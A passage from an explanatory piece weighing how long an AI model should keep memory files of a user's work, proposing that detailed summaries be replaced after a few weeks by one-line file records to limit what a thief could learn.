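An assistant that deleted its records after two days could not find a contract that its user last read a month ago. This is the best argument for keeping records longer, because people are more likely to need help finding a document from last month than one from this morning. An assistant that looks for tasks to automate also needs several weeks of records to detect that someone prepares the same report every Friday.

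But finding an old document takes much less information than a memory file contains. The assistant could delete its detailed summaries after a few weeks and keep one line for each file, with its name, location and the date the user last opened it. If someone opens 30 files a day and each line has 15 words, a year of these lines comes to 112,500 words, less than four days of memory files. A thief would still learn from the name of the severance letter that Khan had received an offer, but the account of what the officer read and wrote that morning would be gone.

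This would make the assistant worse at some things. It could find the contract but not remind the user why they had stopped working on it, and it would have to open many files to find a document from a half-remembered sentence. Users may want to keep that detail for one long project and nothing else. No maker appears to have published figures on the age of the material people ask for, so it is hard to say whether most users would miss the older summaries.
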